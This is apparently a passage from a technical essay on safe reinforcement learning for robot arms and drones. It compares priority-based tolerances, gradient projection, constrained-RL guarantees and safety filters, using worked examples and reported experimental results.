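The two tolerances that worked differ by a factor of 2.5, and the failures on either side of them differ by a factor of 16. The width of the usable range is somewhere between those two factors, so a search that changes the tolerance tenfold at each step could miss it. The experiment used only the point in the square, and the arm's usable range may be wider or narrower.

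The failure at a tolerance of 3.98 is surprising because hitting the obstacle carries a penalty of at least 10. An accurate Q_safe should normally be well over 3.98 lower for a move into the obstacle than for a safe move. The learned Q_safe was probably too high for some of those moves. Designers therefore can't infer a safe tolerance from the penalty. They have to check the learned Q_safe in important states, such as the edge of the block, and choose a tolerance that excludes the moves they want to forbid.

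Dividing the tolerance by the penalty for one violation also makes it easier to judge, because it becomes a number of violations. The values that worked become about 0.06 and 0.16 violations. If motion is random, a tolerance of 0.1 violations permits a move whose chance of a violation is 10 percentage points higher than the safest move's. Ten such moves in a row would lead to at least one violation about 65% of the time, so an arm with unpredictable motion needs a much smaller tolerance than one that moves exactly as commanded.

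The agent identifies forbidden actions using only Q_safe, so it may take one if Q_safe is inaccurate. The first step also causes violations, because an unrestricted agent has to enter the forbidden region to learn the penalty.

### Whether a priority order removes the problem of scale

Rietz and colleagues claim that lexicographic tasks are insensitive to reward scale and discount factors because the agent isn't maximising a weighted combination. In *LPPG-RL*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that PSQD, the method Rietz and colleagues propose, can fail when the Q-values of different objectives differ in scale. They also say it relies on a computationally intensive grid search to estimate values for continuous actions.

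In the table of four moves, multiplying the task reward by 1,000 doesn't change which moves are permitted, so a large task reward can't make the arm enter the block. PSQD does therefore prevent the failure that occurs with a weighted sum. But if the tolerance stays at 1, rescaling the safety reward does change which moves are permitted. If the designer divides it by ten, entering the block rates only 1 below backing away, and the rule permits all four moves. If the designer multiplies it by ten, the rule permits only backing away.

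A difference in scale between Q_safe and Q_task is therefore harmless, so the criticism is too broad on that point. The scale of Q_safe relative to its tolerance does matter, which Rietz and colleagues list as a limitation. With several priorities, each one except the lowest needs a tolerance in its own units.

The discount factor matters for the same reason. Suppose a fast-moving arm takes an action that makes a violation unavoidable 20 steps later. The action's value is about 8 lower than a safe action's at γ = 0.99 but only 1.2 lower at γ = 0.9, where a tolerance of 1.58 would permit it.

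### Removing the part of an update that harms safety

Qiu and colleagues avoid tolerances by working on the gradients. Let g_safe and g_task be the gradients of the two returns. If a small step along g_task would not reduce the safety return, the learner takes it. Otherwise the learner first removes the part that conflicts with safety:

$$d = g_{task} - \frac{g_{safe} \cdot g_{task}}{\lVert g_{safe} \rVert^2}\; g_{safe}$$

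For a network with two parameters, let g_safe = (1, 1) and g_task = (3, −5). Their dot product is −2, so a small step along g_task would reduce the safety return. The formula gives d = (4, −4), whose dot product with g_safe is zero, so a small enough step along d leaves the safety return unchanged. Multiplying the safety reward by 100 changes g_safe to (100, 100), but d is still (4, −4). Scaling the task reward changes only the length of the step.

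With more than two objectives, the learner searches for a direction that harms no higher-priority objective and is as close as possible to the gradient of the lowest-priority one. Qiu and colleagues find it with Dykstra's algorithm, which corrects for one objective at a time and repeats. In a task with one goal, this took about 1 millisecond, compared with 18 milliseconds for the fastest general-purpose solver they tried. With 100 goals, the two methods took about the same time.

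The corrected direction has no component along g_safe, so it leaves safety unchanged, and an agent that already goes through the obstacle may keep doing so while it improves on the task. The method therefore picks a priority level at random for each update and improves that objective, subject to the ones above it. With two rewards, about half of the updates target safety alone.

The tests used a point that had to stay on a map, avoid a rectangular obstacle and reach a goal behind it, in that order of priority. The table shows average returns over ten seeds, and an obstacle return of zero means no collisions:

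| Method | Obstacle | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu's projection method | −19 | 714 |
| Skalse and colleagues' policy method | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG-RL without random priority levels | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG-RL | 0 | 427 |

Only the full method avoided the obstacle, but it lost about 40% of the goal return. In two further tasks with two goals each, it was again the only method to complete every objective. Tercan and Prabhu's method avoided the obstacle in those tasks but did not complete the second goal. Qiu and colleagues attribute this failure to the method's thresholds, which are hard to set without knowing the rewards in advance.

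These results support gradient projection as a way to avoid tuning a tolerance, but all of them come from a point moving on a flat map. The comparison also leaves out PSQD, so it doesn't show whether gradient projection works better than PSQD. The rule protects safety only when steps are small and gradients are accurate. Learners estimate gradients from a limited number of episodes, so a single update can still make the agent less safe.

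### Keeping to the limit throughout training

In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) treat safety as a separate constraint and let the designer state preferences only among the task rewards. They prove that an agent can stay within the safety limit in every episode. Their way of combining the task rewards can reach every trade-off on the Pareto front of safe policies, including ones that a weighted sum misses.

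The proof assumes that the designer already has a policy that stays strictly below the limit, and knows how many violations it causes on average. For the arm, staying still outside the block will do. Call its average number of violations C₀, and let U be the highest average that the data so far allow for a new policy. If U is above the limit d, the algorithm runs the known policy instead of the new one with probability

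$$\psi = \frac{U - d}{U - C_0}$$

Suppose the limit is 1 and an episode lasts 100 steps. At the start, the new policy might commit a violation on every step, so U = 100 and the arm stays still in 99% of episodes. Once the data show that the new policy commits at most four violations, the arm stays still in 75% of episodes and follows the new policy in the rest.

The limit applies to an average, so that mixture may still send the arm through the block in one episode out of four. Li and colleagues count this as zero constraint violation because they define a violation as an expected cost above the limit. Their guarantee therefore doesn't mean that the arm never enters the region.

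The designer can't fix this by setting the limit to zero, because no policy could then stay strictly below it. A very small limit is possible but expensive. The bound on how far the final policy falls short on the task contains the factor

$$\Bigl(\frac{H}{d - C_0}\Bigr)^2$$

where H is the number of steps in an episode. Lowering the limit from 1 to 0.01, with C₀ = 0, makes this factor 10,000 times larger. Keeping the dominant part of the bound the same would then take 100 million times as many episodes. Typical problems may be easier than this worst case.

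The guarantee holds with high probability, and only for finite sets of states and actions. Li and colleagues also relax the assumptions about the known policy. If its violation rate is unknown, the algorithm first runs that policy until it can estimate the rate well enough. If no safe policy is known, the algorithm searches for one, and the total excess over the limit during the search stays below a constant. The bound grows with the number of states, which makes the method impractical for an arm whose state consists of 18 continuous numbers.

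### Overriding unsafe actions

A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out. The filter in the drone experiments by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues uses a model to predict the next 20 steps, with a margin for the model's errors. The filter searches for a sequence of actions that obeys every constraint and ends in a state where a simple backup controller can keep the drone safe. If the proposed action can begin such a sequence, the drone carries it out. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the closest action that can.

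The filter has to look ahead because an arm that is still outside the block may already be moving too fast to stop in time. If the block is fixed and the arm's shape is known, the filter can also check every link, whereas the penalty in the arm experiment covered only the joints. The exchange rate no longer determines whether the arm enters the block, because the filter stops any shortcut the policy proposes from being carried out.

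Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested whether the filter should already be active during training. A simulated drone had to follow a figure-eight whose outer edges lay slightly outside the permitted space, so perfect tracking would have broken the rules. They filtered every action, subtracted a penalty that grew with the size of the filter's correction, and started episodes only in states from which the drone could stay safe. For comparison, they trained ordinary agents with no filter, some of them with a fixed penalty for each violation:

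| Training method | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 82.8% |
| No filter, best fixed penalty | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction penalty and safe starts | 0.22% |

The remaining 0.22% arose because the researchers had softened the constraints so that the filter could always find an answer. In the final test, with the filter on for every agent, there were no violations. Agents trained with the filter scored up to 2% higher than the best agents trained without it, and moved more smoothly. The fixed penalty also had a narrow useful range, as training failed to converge when the penalty exceeded 1, the highest reward available per step.

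The filter made each training step about five times slower, but the agents needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a good return. In a more detailed simulator, which was already slow, the difference in speed was only about 13%.

The researchers then flew a real drone five times with each policy trained in simulation. Policies trained with the filter scored up to 20% higher than one trained with neither filter nor penalty, but only 1.5% higher than one trained with a fixed penalty. The real drone deviated from its model by as much as 0.127 in a single step, but the researchers set the filter's error margin at 0.052 because of outliers. The filter's guarantee holds only while errors stay within that margin, so in these flights it did not cover every error they had measured.

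A filter also makes learning harder because it can turn different proposals into the same action. If the highest safe speed is 1, proposals of 1.5 and 5 earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one that was nearly safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Penalizing the correction makes the rewards differ again. For instance, a penalty of 0.1 times the squared correction subtracts 0.025 for the proposal of 1.5 and 1.6 for the proposal of 5.

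The designer can treat the filter as part of the environment, or build it into the policy network and pass gradients through it during training. The first option is simpler because the learning algorithm stays the same. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing does more harm in the second, because it removes information directly from the gradient. With a suitable remedy, however, the second option matched or outperformed the first in a range of tasks.

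The filter has to stay on after training. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed it, every agent broke the constraints, including those trained with large correction penalties.

### The price of a strict priority

Under a strict priority order, the agent gives up any amount of task success for any gain in safety. Suppose one route takes a minute and has a 1 in a million chance of a violation, while another takes a year and has a 0.9 in a million chance. The agent takes the second route. For a real robot, two routes almost never carry exactly the same risk, so the task reward would hardly ever affect the choice.

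In the LPPG-RL experiments, staying on the map had the highest priority. The full method scored 98 on it, while the methods that hit the obstacle scored 100. A strict priority order would therefore rank the colliding agents first on these averages. Qiu and colleagues attribute the missing two points to leftover exploration noise and count the objective as complete, which is sensible but in effect tolerates a small shortfall.

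A tolerance answers the objection by treating very small differences in safety as ties, but the agent may then use up the whole tolerance for a trivial gain. If the rule permits one violation in 10,000 episodes, nothing in the priority order discourages the arm from taking that risk to save a single step. A designer can discourage such small risks by also subtracting a moderate penalty for violations from the task reward, while the priority rule still excludes large ones.

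The objection is weaker against a rule that only refuses to trade violations for task reward. If a person works inside the forbidden region, a designer may reasonably decide that no saving in time justifies entering it. The problem arises when the safety reward also includes things that matter much less, such as a penalty for passing close to the arch. Under a strict order, the arm then accepts any delay to gain an extra centimetre of clearance. If the designer makes the safety reward count only violations and moves the preference for clearance into the task reward, all routes without violations tie on safety, and the arm can choose a detour of 30 steps over one of 1,000.
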